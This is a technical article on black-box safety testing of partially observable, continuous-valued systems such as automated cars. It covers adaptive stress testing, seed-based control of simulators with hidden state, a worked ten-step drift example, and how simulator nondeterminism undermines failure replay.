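# Black-box safety testing of partially observable, continuous-valued systems

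## What is tested, what the tester sees and why search is hard

Black-box safety testing means looking for dangerous behaviour in a machine or program by running it and watching the results, without reasoning from its internals. Engineers use it on collision avoidance software for aircraft and ships, on automated vehicles, and on other software that controls physical equipment. They do much of the work in simulation because trials on real roads or in real airspace can be too dangerous while a design is still changing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "safety validation" for the wider job of investigating whether a system meets a safety requirement in its operating environment.

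Safety testing is especially hard when the tester can't read the system's internals or see everything the simulator holds in memory, and when every input is a real number instead of an item on a list. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for this setting. Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely way a system can fail. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its choices by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

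### A car and a pedestrian

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a scenario in which a car approaches a crosswalk on a neighbourhood road while one pedestrian crosses. The car starts 35 metres from the crosswalk, travelling at 11.2 metres per second (about 25 miles per hour), and the pedestrian starts 2 metres from it, walking at 1 metre per second. At that speed, the car reaches the crosswalk in a little over three seconds.

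The software that drives the car is the *system under test*. In the original version of the scenario, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. The modification makes the car treat the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle to follow, so it stops at the crosswalk. The *environment* is everything the software has to cope with, which here means the road, the pedestrian and the car's sensor errors. The *simulator* is the program that runs the system and environment together, step by step. In each time step, it moves the pedestrian, the sensors measure the pedestrian's position and velocity with some error, a tracker smooths the measurements, the driving software computes an acceleration, and the simulator moves the car.

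A *disturbance* is any random quantity in the simulation that the tester may choose. The crosswalk simulation has six per step: two components of the pedestrian's acceleration, two errors in the measured position and two in the measured velocity. In other simulations, a disturbance might be the weather or another driver. A *disturbance model* is the probability distribution for how likely each disturbance is in operation. Koren and colleagues used a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero for all six, so on average the pedestrian keeps a constant velocity and the sensors are right.

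The *horizon* is the maximum number of steps in a run. The shortest horizon Koren and colleagues tried that covered the encounter was 100 steps, so a full run takes 600 real numbers as input. This sequence of disturbances, or the sequence of positions and speeds it produces, is the run's *trajectory*. The tester is looking for a *failure event*, which here is a collision.

A collision involves both the car and the pedestrian, so a tester cannot check for one by examining the driving software alone. The tester has to run the combined system, in which the car and the pedestrian react to each other over time.

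This driving software has a flaw that its designers knew about. It ignores anyone who is not yet in the road, so a person who moves quickly off the kerb can get in front of the car before it brakes. An engineer reading the code would spot this quickly, but a black-box tester has to find it by choosing disturbances and watching runs. Koren and colleagues' searches found collisions caused by this flaw.

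### Black, grey and white boxes

With white-box access, the tester has a description of the system to reason from, such as equations or a formal model. With black-box access, the tester can only supply inputs and record outputs. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, a tester might have the design of the braking controller but not of the vision system that feeds it.

Corso and colleagues count a system as a black box if nobody has given the tester its model *or* if the model is too complex to reason about. A neural network with billions of weights therefore qualifies even if the tester has all the weights. Suppliers may also hide a model for commercial reasons. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests ship collision avoidance in a simulation that joins compiled component models from different suppliers.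 Compiling a component hides its algorithm, which protects the supplier's intellectual property. Outside assessors often have to treat a system as a black box, and a post from the Stanford AI Lab names third-party organisations that assess systems for regulators among the natural users of black-box methods.

### Two meanings of "partially observable"

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a mathematical model of making decisions in sequence. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each move. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the decision-maker receives only observations that depend on the state, usually with some randomness, and has to act on the history of those observations.

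The phrase "partially observable" is ambiguous because a safety test has two decision-makers, the system and the tester, and papers apply it to both.

The car's software never receives the pedestrian's true position, only noisy measurements of it, smoothed by the tracker. The car's behaviour therefore depends on what the sensors reported over many steps, not just on where the pedestrian is now, and the same physical scene can end in a stop or a collision. The tester has to search over measurement errors, which make up four of the six disturbances, as well as the pedestrian's movements, and has to account for failures that build up from a series of small errors.

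For the tester, the actions are the disturbances and the state is everything the simulator holds in memory: positions, speeds, the tracker's running estimates, and any variables the driving software keeps between steps. Often the tester can't read it. The aircraft collision avoidance software that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program that kept its own memory between calls. In the ship study, the components expose only their interfaces. The part of the simulator's state that the search can neither read nor set is the *hidden state*, and it causes different problems from noisy sensors. The search can't determine whether two runs have reached the same situation, learn a rule such as "when the pedestrian is here and the car there, accelerate", or save a promising moment and restart from it. From outside, the simulator no longer looks Markov, because the same disturbance after the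 same visible events can lead to different results. To address this, Sitorus and colleagues gave their search a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier observations.

Black-box testing and partial observability can each occur without the other. A tester may have full access to the simulated memory of a car with poor sensors, and a car with perfect sensors may be supplied as a program the tester can't look inside. In the crosswalk study, one search built a tree of possible runs and treated the simulator as entirely closed, while the other, a neural network, received the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car at every step.

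### Real numbers, long runs and rare failures

A search program for a board game can list the legal moves, try each one and return to the good ones. Real-valued disturbances can't be listed this way. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, explain how this affects an ordinary tree search. The probability of drawing the same real number twice from a continuous distribution is zero, so every simulated run opens a new branch at the first step, no later run passes through that branch, and the tree gets wider but never deeper. Any method that evaluates a situation by averaging over repeated visits has the same problem, because random sampling alone never produces them.

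Continuous values also change what "likely" means. Each individual trajectory has probability zero, so the disturbance model instead assigns it a probability *density*, which is probability per unit of the measured quantity. Densities can rank trajectories, but unlike probabilities, they depend on the units of measurement and can exceed 1. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of almost 4 at its peak. To get a probability, the density must be integrated over a region of trajectories.

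Even if the tester allows each of the six crosswalk disturbances only three values (low, middle and high), no plausible amount of computing could try every possible run. One step offers 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and 100 steps offer 729¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10²⁸⁶, different runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the horizon.

Formal verification considers all of these futures at once. Engineers build a mathematical model of the system and prove that the safety requirement holds for every behaviour the model allows. Lee and colleagues describe two main families of methods: model checking, which examines all the states and paths of the model, and automated theorem proving, which searches for a logical proof. A successful result establishes that the model contains no failures, which simulation can't do here, however many runs the tester makes. But formal verification needs a white-box description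 of the system, and because it is exhaustive, it scales badly to large state spaces. In practice engineers simplify the model or verify only part of the system, and the guarantee then covers only that simplified model or part. If a theorem prover finds no proof, it remains unknown whether the requirement holds.

Failures are also rare, because safety validation usually comes late in development, after engineers have removed the easy ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the crash rate of average human drivers at 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or one crash in about 330,000 miles. For Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, it estimates 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile in simulation, or one crash in about 330 miles. Random simulated driving would expose Autoware's problems in an afternoon but would show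 almost nothing about a system as safe as an average human driver. The serious failures of a mature system are rarer still. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports about 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, with 94% (47) fewer serious-injury crashes than its human benchmark over the same distance. Those figures imply about three such crashes, or one in some 70 million miles.

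### Three tasks

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ be a disturbance trajectory over $T$ steps and $p(x)$ its density under the disturbance model. If the disturbances are the only source of randomness in the simulation, each $x$ produces exactly one run, and the trajectories that end in the failure event form a set $F$. Corso and colleagues distinguish three things a tester may want to know about $F$.

*Falsification* asks for any member of it:

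$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } x \in F.$$

Searching for failures, or falsification, makes sense because a single example is enough to refute a safety requirement of the form "this bad event never happens". Its weakness is that for many systems some failure always exists. Lee and colleagues give the case of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, when no driving software could avoid a crash. A search that returns this scenario has found a failure, as the tester asked, but engineers learn very little from it.

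The *most likely failure* is the failing trajectory with the highest density:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in F} \; p(x).$$

In their 2020 paper, Koren and colleagues give two reasons to look for the most likely failure trajectory, $x^{*}$. It can reveal a failure mode that engineers can then fix, and every other failing trajectory is at most as likely. With real-valued disturbances, this bounds the probability density of each failing trajectory but not the overall probability of failure, because a large region of individually unlikely failures can hold more probability than the neighbourhood of $x^{*}$.

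The *failure probability* answers that question, and it is the number that matters most for certification:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int_F p(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}$ equals 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise, so its average over random runs is the share of runs that fail.

### The ten-step drift

Realistic simulators don't come with exact answers to these questions, which makes it hard to tell whether a method has worked. The *ten-step drift* is a toy problem that does have exact answers. Its simulator draws ten independent disturbances from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and adds them up, like small random errors accumulating in an instrument. The system fails if the sum after the tenth step exceeds 15.

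Anyone who knows the rule can easily falsify the system, for example with ten disturbances of 2, which sum to 20. The density of a trajectory is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum x_t^2)$, so the most likely failure is the trajectory with the smallest sum of squares among those whose sum passes 15. This trajectory spreads the total evenly, with all ten disturbances just above 1.5. Its sum of squares is about 22.5, against 40 for the ten 2s, which makes it about 6,300 times denser. A single jump to 15 with nine zeros has a sum of squares of 225 and is too unlikely to matter in practice.

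The failure probability follows from a standard fact about normal distributions. The sum of ten independent standard normal variables is itself normal, with mean 0 and variance 10, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.162$. The threshold of 15 lies $15/3.162 \approx 4.743$ standard deviations above the mean, and

$$P_{\text{fail}} = 1 - \Phi(4.743) \approx 1.05 \times 10^{-6},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The system fails about once in a million runs.

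Now suppose the tester knows none of this and uses plain Monte Carlo simulation, drawing runs at random from the disturbance model and counting failures. Write $p$ for the failure probability and $m$ for the average number of runs up to and including the first failure. The tester always makes one run, and with probability $1-p$ it doesn't fail and the tester has to start again, so $m = 1 + (1-p)m$. This gives $m = 1/p$, or about 950,000 runs. After that many runs, the chance of having seen no failure is still $(1-p)^{1/p} \approx e^{-1}$, or about 37%.

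Estimating the probability takes far more. With $N$ independent runs, the natural estimate is the fraction that failed. Each run contributes a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, which has variance $p(1-p)$, so the fraction has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

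A relative error of 10% requires $Np = 100$, so the tester needs to see about a hundred failures. At an average of one failure per 950,000 runs, that takes about 95 million runs. Because the 10% is one standard deviation, roughly one estimate in three will still be off by more than 10%. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result as a rule of thumb: estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ requires about 10ʳ⁺² runs.

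The drift takes almost no time to simulate, so 95 million runs of it are feasible. At one second per run, they would take three years on a single processor, and Monteiro and colleagues mention industrial simulations that need up to several days of processor time. The mileage needed also rises as the system improves. If crashes occur independently, estimating their rate to about 10% requires a hundred crashes, which would take about 33,000 miles for Autoware and about 33 million for a driver who crashes at the human rate. Liu and colleagues judge brute-force mileage impractical even in simulation. They obtained their Autoware figure by importance sampling, which makes dangerous encounters more frequent and then weights the results to recover the true rate.

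## Driving a simulator whose state is hidden

Random simulation is slow because it doesn't use the results of earlier runs to guide later ones. A search uses the result of each step to choose the next disturbances, so it needs some control over the simulator, even if most of the state is hidden.

### Three calls

Lee and colleagues reduce this control to three functions that the simulator has to offer.

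- *Initialise* resets the simulator to its starting state, which must be the same every time.
- *Step* advances the simulation by one time step and returns three values: the *likelihood*, which is the density of that step's disturbances under the disturbance model; a *failure flag*, which is true if the failure event has occurred; and the *miss distance*, a number saying how close the run is to a failure, such as the gap between the car and the pedestrian.
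- *IsTerminal* returns true once the run is over, either because the failure event occurred or because the run reached its horizon.

No position, speed or sensor reading has to leave the simulator. For the ten-step drift, the whole interface fits in a few lines:

```
Initialise:   sum = 0;  t = 0
Step(seed):   set the random number generator to seed
              draw x from the standard normal distribution
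              sum = sum + x;  t = t + 1
              return density of x,  (t = 10 and sum > 15),  max(0, 15 - sum)
IsTerminal:   return (t = 10)
```

Published versions differ in which state they evaluate. Lee and colleagues' Step computes the failure flag and miss distance for the state *before* the new disturbance takes effect, while the flag in Koren and colleagues' crosswalk study describes the state after it. If a search is written for one convention and the simulator uses the other, the search attributes each result to the wrong disturbance.

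Using this interface requires access to the code that draws the disturbances, because the likelihood has to come from that code. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, therefore call the simulator a grey box and only the system under test a black box. They tested a component that turns a flight plan into a predicted flight path, taken from a commercial flight management system still in development. They wrote the environment themselves, including the distributions for waypoints and winds, so they could compute the likelihood. The failure flag and miss distance came from the component's output, so they didn't need access to its internals.

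### Setting values and setting seeds

The interface lets the search pass Step either the disturbance values themselves or a *seed*. With disturbance values, the search chooses, for example, how much to accelerate the pedestrian or shift the measured position. A seed is the starting integer from which a pseudorandom number generator produces a stream of numbers that look random. Simulators get their random numbers from such a generator, and the same seed always gives the same stream. A search that sets the seed before each step therefore determines the disturbances in that step without specifying their values or learning what they were.

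Direct control requires the simulator to accept every disturbance as an input. That is easy if the testers wrote the environment. In an older or larger program, someone must find each place where the code draws a random number and replace the draw with a value from outside. Seed control requires only that all the randomness come from a generator that the search can reset at each step. Lee and colleagues note that software simulators usually make it easy to set a global seed.

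Koren and colleagues used both kinds of control on the same pedestrian crossing. Their tree search chose seeds, while their neural network output the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the program drew the six disturbances directly. The network found collisions that were more likely to occur, and it made fewer calls to Step. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeds, because the two searches used different learning algorithms and only the network received any of the simulator's state. But Koren and colleagues attribute much of the gap in likelihood to noise that built up over the many steps of the tree search's runs, a problem that comes with using seeds.

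A seed fixes all six disturbances together, so the search can't keep a useful pedestrian movement while setting the four sensor errors to zero. A normally distributed disturbance drawn at random has a log density half a unit below the peak on average, because the mean of $x^2/2$ is one half for a standard normal variable. Over the crosswalk's 600 disturbances, the log density of a typical random run is therefore about 300 units below that of the run in which every disturbance takes its most likely value, a factor of about 10¹³⁰ in density. Choosing good seeds recovers only a little of this difference, while direct control can recover nearly all of it by leaving a disturbance at its most likely value wherever it doesn't matter to the failure.

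### How a list of seeds stands in for a state

A *seed-action simulator* is a simulator with hidden state that the search controls only by choosing a seed at each step. The name reflects that the seeds are the search's actions. Its usefulness rests on one property. Given the starting state and the seed, the next state is fixed, even though the search can't read either state. Two seeds fix the state after two steps, and in general the list

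$$\bar{s}_t = [\bar{x}_0, \bar{x}_1, \dots, \bar{x}_{t-1}]$$

identifies the hidden state after $t$ steps, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the seed in step $i$. To return to that state, the search calls Initialise and passes the same seeds to Step in the same order. Lee and colleagues needed this for their compiled collision avoidance software.

A tree search over seeds can work while the simulator's state stays hidden, because it only needs to link what it learns to a point in the simulation and return to that point. The record of a failure is also small, since a hundred integers are enough to reproduce a hundred-step collision for an engineer to watch.

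Direct control permits the same kind of replay. Koren and colleagues point out that a history of disturbance values identifies a hidden state as well as a seed does, provided the values cover everything random in the simulation. Testers can easily miss a source of randomness. If they expose the pedestrian's acceleration but forget a random delay in the braking system, replay fails. A seed covers that delay automatically, as long as the seeded generator produces it.

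Seeds are more practical than saved states for simulators built from many modules, because no module has to export its memory. A large simulator may have separate modules for the weather, the sensors, the vehicle and its software, each with its own memory. Saving the full state would require every module to export its memory and later load it again, which Lee and colleagues describe as a major inconvenience that can break the modular design.

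Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov (2026) applied the method beyond vehicles in *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification*, using it to plan simulated stress tests of semiconductor devices. One master seed fixes the hidden properties of the simulated device, and a fixed rule converts each later seed into a voltage, current density, temperature and duration. Exact replay also requires seeding the measurement noise, because an unseeded generator would produce different measurements each time from the same list of seeds. The noise seed is therefore computed from the run, the time step and the chosen stress setting.

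When the list of seeds substitutes for the state, two different lists may lead to practically the same situation, with the car and pedestrian in the same places. The search can't detect this, so it has to learn about that situation twice.

### The drift with ten seeds per step

A simple search on the ten-step drift shows how much control the seeds give. At the first step, the search tries ten seeds and keeps the one that leaves the smallest miss distance. At each later step, it tries ten new seeds from the state the last kept seed led to and again keeps the best. It never reads the sum or the individual draws.

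Since the miss distance shrinks as the sum grows, the best of ten seeds is the one with the largest of ten standard normal draws. The largest of ten has a mean of 1.539 and a variance of 0.344. Ten such draws add up to a mean of 15.39 and a variance of 3.44, or a standard deviation of 1.86. Treating the sum as roughly normal,

$$P(\text{sum} > 15) \approx 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{15 - 15.39}{1.86}\right) \approx 0.58.$$

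The search finds a failure on 58% of attempts, in a system that fails about once in a million random runs. It works so well because it breaks one very rare event into ten ordinary ones. Each requires a draw of only about 1.5, which turns up once in every fifteen tries. The search keeps each good draw before looking for the next, whereas random simulation has to get all ten in the same run by luck.

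The cost depends on whether the simulator can save its state and reload it. If it can, each trial takes one simulated step, and ten trials at each of ten steps make 100. If it can't, every trial has to start from Initialise and replay the kept seeds. A trial at step $t$ then takes $t$ simulated steps, for a total of

$$10 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 550.$$

The search needs about 950 simulated steps on average to find a failure by replay, including the steps spent on attempts that end without one. Random simulation needs about 950,000 runs of ten steps each, or 9.5 million steps, so the search takes about 10,000 times fewer steps even though replay is wasteful.

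Replay takes more simulation than reloading, and the gap grows as runs get longer. With $n$ trials at each of $T$ steps, reloading takes $nT$ simulated steps and replay takes $nT(T+1)/2$, which is $(T+1)/2$ times as many. For a 100-step run like the crosswalk's, that is about 50 times as many. Only searches that stop partway and try alternatives need these extra steps. Lee and colleagues' tree search simulates every run from start to finish anyway, so it reaches the states it revisits without extra simulation.

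Moss and colleagues reduce computation in two further ways. Their search stores the outcome of each seed at each visited point and reuses it on later visits, which is safe because a seed always gives the same outcome at a given point. And since their component takes a complete flight plan as input, the search builds the plan waypoint by waypoint and runs the slow component only once, when the plan is complete.

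The drift makes this greedy rule look more effective than it is. Each large draw immediately brings the failure closer, so the best seed now is also the best in the long run. In the crosswalk scenario, however, a pedestrian who first hangs back and then steps out may be more dangerous than one who starts closer to the car. A search that always keeps the smallest current miss distance would discard that run early.

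### What a seed cannot do

Seeds have no useful order or distance. Seed 42 is no more like seed 41 than like seed 9,000,000, so a good result with one seed doesn't help predict how its neighbours will do. A tester with direct control can try disturbances of 0.5 and 1.0 in the drift, see the miss distance fall, and guess that 1.5 will do better still. Seeds give no such trend to follow, however many have been tried. This rules out any method that follows a slope or fits a curve through past results, at least at the level of a single step. Past results can only show which of the tried seeds are worth building on.

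A *tried* seed can sometimes be useful at another step. In the drift, the disturbance model never changes, so a seed that gives 1.6 at the first step gives 1.6 at every step. A tester who noticed this could try ten seeds once and then use the best one ten times, which takes 20 simulated steps in total. The run fails if the best draw exceeds 1.5, which happens about half the time. This works only if the simulator draws the same random quantities in the same order at every step. In a driving simulator, it would stop working as soon as another car entered the scene and used up some of the random numbers.

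The more serious limit is that seeds can only draw from the disturbance model. Suppose a system fails only when one sensor error exceeds five standard deviations at one particular step. If the error is normally distributed, the search has to try about 3.5 million seeds at that step, on average, to find the failure. The ten-seed method has no advantage here, because there is no series of smaller successes to build on. A tester with direct control could set the error to 5.1 standard deviations and trigger the failure in one run. Trying more seeds per step raises the largest draw very slowly, from an average of 2.5 standard deviations among a hundred seeds to 3.2 among a thousand and only 4.9 among a million.

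Some disturbances may be impossible to produce with any seed. Elhagrasy and colleagues use integer seeds from 0 to 2³² − 1, about 4.3 billion values. If each seed gave one normal draw, probably none of the draws would fall more than 6.5 standard deviations from the mean. Lee and colleagues define a seed as a list of integers, which allows many more seeds, though no search could try them all.

Whether this is a defect depends on how far the tester trusts the disturbance model. If five-sigma sensor errors really occur once in 3.5 million readings, it is reasonable for a search to produce them rarely. But if the real sensor has a fault that the normal distribution leaves out, seed control will almost certainly miss the resulting failure. Direct control at least lets the tester examine what such a fault would do.

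### When the same seeds give a different run

Replay requires a deterministic simulator, one that always produces the same run from the same starting state and seeds. Many simulators aren't deterministic. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, separate intentional from unintentional nondeterminism. Developers add the intentional kind to imitate things like unpredictable drivers, and a seed can control it. Unintentional nondeterminism comes from bugs or from the way the software runs on the computer, and setting a seed doesn't remove it.

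Parallel computing is a common reason that repeated runs of a simulator give different results. A computer rounds the result of every addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$ in the last digit. The same operations in the same order give the same rounding error each time, but when several processor cores share the work, the order can depend on which core finishes first. The resulting tiny difference in a car's position may decide whether another driver yields. A program that schedules its work by the real clock instead of simulated time has a similar problem, because the outcome depends on how busy the computer is.

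Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured the effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. They scripted six encounters at a T-junction and repeated each 1,000 times with identical inputs. Every car and pedestrian followed a preset path and no driving software took part, so the variation had to come from the simulator and the computer. They also ran other programs to load the processor and graphics card to levels up to 95%. The table gives the largest standard deviation in the position of any car or pedestrian at any moment.

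| Actors | Collision | All loads, whole run | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | No | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles | Yes | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles, one pedestrian | No | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two vehicles, one pedestrian | Yes | 59 cm | Under a billionth of a cm |
| Two pedestrians | No | Under a billionth of a cm | Under a billionth of a cm |
| Two pedestrians | Yes | Under a billionth of a cm | Under a billionth of a cm |

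Chance and colleagues set 1 cm as the largest deviation they could tolerate when distinguishing a collision from a near miss. Collisions involving a vehicle led to larger deviations at every load. In one encounter, even a car that took no part in the collision left its usual path about five seconds later. A search can avoid these deviations by ending each run at the first collision, but load also has an effect. Above about 75% load, vehicles deviated by more than 1 cm even when nothing collided. Running many simulations in parallel, the obvious way to speed up a search, raises the load.

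In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how many tests pass on some runs and fail on others. They combined the simulators CARLA and BeamNG with several driving systems to make five test setups, generated 1,000 random tests for each (100 for the slowest) and ran every test ten times. In a setup with one car on an empty single-lane road, about 1% of tests gave inconsistent results. With Pylot, a driving system made of separate modules, the figure was at most 6%, depending on the safety requirement. It reached 16% with CARLA's built-in controller, 40% with Transfuser, which drives with a single neural network, and 74% with BeamNG's own driver. These figures include any randomness in the driving systems as well as in the simulators, and either can disrupt a search that relies on replay.

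Amini and colleagues watched videos of all ten runs for 40 of the inconsistent tests. Only one test had a run that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets vanished and left the car off the ground. A tester could throw out such an obvious glitch, but the other 39 tests showed unstable control or small differences between otherwise normal drives, and some of those differences decided whether there was a crash.

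Osikowicz and colleagues tried to rule out the driving system as a cause by running TransFuser++, a neural network driver, with fixed weights and controlled randomness. They ran it ten times on each of 128 CARLA scenarios. In 40 scenarios (31.3%), the number of violations of at least one safety requirement varied between runs. In the most variable scenario, a bug let the car drive through a street barrier every time. The car's motion looked the same in each run, but CARLA's collision detector reported anywhere from zero to five collisions. MetaDrive, a lighter simulator with a simpler driver, gave consistent results in all 200 of its scenarios.

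Their larger follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, used a newer CARLA release and 220 scenarios. No scenario replayed exactly, and 96 (43.6%) gave inconsistent violation counts over ten runs. In MetaDrive, 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave inconsistent counts. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs differed within the first three sensor observations, which Osikowicz and colleagues attribute to how CARLA sets up a scenario. If Initialise in a seed-action simulator doesn't return to the same starting state, every list of seeds is unreliable from its first entry.

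The system under test can also make results vary between runs. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied software that assigns lifts to waiting passengers. The simulator is deterministic, but the software uses a genetic algorithm, a randomised search procedure, so the same passengers can get different lifts on each run. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), 30 repeats of the same driving simulation gave different results even with the sensor noise switched off. The causes were a nondeterministic solver in the car's motion controller and software components that were not synchronised with one another.

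A search makes these problems worse because it favors runs that fail by chance. Suppose the drift had an extra error at each step that no seed controlled, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over ten steps, these errors add up to a standard deviation of 0.95. A list of seeds whose own draws sum to 14 would then fail in about one replay in seven. A search that tries many such lists will eventually see one fail because of these extra errors, report it as a failure and base later attempts on it, but the engineer who replays it will most likely see nothing wrong. Long runs are especially hard to reproduce. If each step had just a 1% chance of departing from the original, only 37% of 100-step replays would come out the same. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test autonomous vehicles, a tester described critical failures that appear only occasionally and are hard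 to reproduce under identical conditions. The participants knew of no general solution.

### A repeatability check before the search

A tester can find out whether replay works before spending any effort on a search.

1. **Replay random lists of seeds.** Draw at least 30 lists, preferably across different scenarios, and run each at least ten times. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest these numbers as a rule of thumb for driving scenarios; at five minutes per run, the check takes 25 hours. Compare the likelihood, failure flag and miss distance at every step, as well as any logs the simulator keeps.
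2. **Copy the conditions of the real search.** Use the full horizon and the planned number of parallel simulations, and run other lists between repeats. MetaDrive failed to reset properly when Osikowicz and colleagues ran several scenarios in sequence, a fault that repeating a single scenario in a fresh program might not expose.
3. **Look at the worst deviation, not the average.** In one of Chance and colleagues' early tests, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by around 10 cm. A check with 100 repeats would have missed all such runs 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing a deviation that occurs in a fraction $f$ of runs, the tester needs about $3/f$ repeats, which is 1,000 in this case.
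4. **Find the first difference.** If the simulator sends the system different inputs while everything before them matches, the fault is in the simulator. If the inputs match and the system responds differently, the fault is in the system.

The acceptable deviation depends on the failure event. A deviation of a millimetre may not matter when the failure is a collision between cars, but a change in the failure flag always matters.

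As a first remedy, Chance and colleagues recommend using a fixed time step, a fixed seed for every source of randomness and the same software version throughout. CARLA also needs its synchronous mode, which stops sensor data from arriving out of order. They also recommend keeping the computer's load at or below 75% and closing programs that the simulation doesn't need. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation under heavy load but didn't remove it, and tying it to a single processor core gave only a 2% improvement. These settings don't guarantee repeatable runs, since Chance and colleagues measured the 59 cm with synchronous mode and a fixed time step already switched on. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) also reports that CARLA's pedestrians move at random even when the seed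 is the same.

Initialise needs particular care because many runs diverge at the start. In their first study, Osikowicz and colleagues fixed MetaDrive's fault by explicitly rebuilding the environment before each scenario. Restarting the whole simulator is a cruder version of the same idea. Another option is to switch to a more repeatable simulator, but the same scenarios may not fail in both.

If some randomness remains, the tester has to estimate each seed list's probability of failure by running it repeatedly. In one Pylot setup, Amini and colleagues found 19 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle when their random search ran each test once, and 66 when the search ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. On a deterministic simulator, the extra runs would have found nothing new. Running every test ten times takes ten times as much simulation time, so they trained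 classifiers to predict from a single run which tests were inconsistent and worth repeating. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct and the share of inconsistent tests that are flagged, were between 82% and 96% in three setups.

Valle and colleagues cut parts out of a failing test to find a shorter one that still fails. To save runs, their faster methods accept a promising cut provisionally and run the full set of repeats only when needed. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the discarded parts had added randomness unrelated to the failure.

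## Choosing the disturbances and their probabilities

Even on a perfectly repeatable simulator, a search can find only the failures that its disturbances can cause. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which quantities may vary and how likely each value is.

### What may vary

Common disturbances are sensor errors, the movements of other road users or aircraft, the weather, and the initial conditions. Some, such as sensor errors, change at every step, while others, such as a car's starting distance or the grip of the road, keep one value for the whole run.

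Every quantity the tester leaves fixed rules out a class of failures. In their aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues varied the pilots' intended manoeuvres but gave the aircraft noiseless sensors and had every pilot obey the collision avoidance system perfectly after a fixed delay. Their search could not have found a near-collision caused by a bad radar reading or by a pilot who never complied. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, warn against similarly simplifying crosswalk tests by assuming that pedestrians walk in a straight line and varying only their speed. The tester then has only one number to search over, but cannot find failures in which a pedestrian wanders off that line into a sensor's blind spot.

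Initial conditions can determine which flaw a test finds. In the original crosswalk study by Koren and colleagues, a pedestrian who started 2 metres back had to turn towards the car to get hit, so the pedestrian was at fault. A pedestrian who started 4 metres back could get hit just by walking on, and that collision exposed the software's known flaw with people still on the kerb. The tree search also needed about 265 times fewer simulated steps to find it. Koren and Kochenderfer later varied five starting values, including the car's distance (26 to 44 metres) and the pedestrian's speed (0 to 2 metres per second). Testing ten values of each would require 100,000 starting situations, so they trained one neural network to handle the whole range.

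Each added disturbance enlarges the space to be searched, but how many more simulated steps this requires depends on the search method. When Koren and colleagues added a second pedestrian, the number of disturbances per step rose from six to twelve. Their tree search then needed roughly three times as many simulated steps, while their neural network needed only a quarter more.

Most published methods use a narrower set of disturbances. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent work with 21 practitioners from a car maker. Of the eight search-based methods they covered, five vary how other traffic behaves and three vary the scene and environment more generally. The review doesn't list sensor errors for any of the eight.

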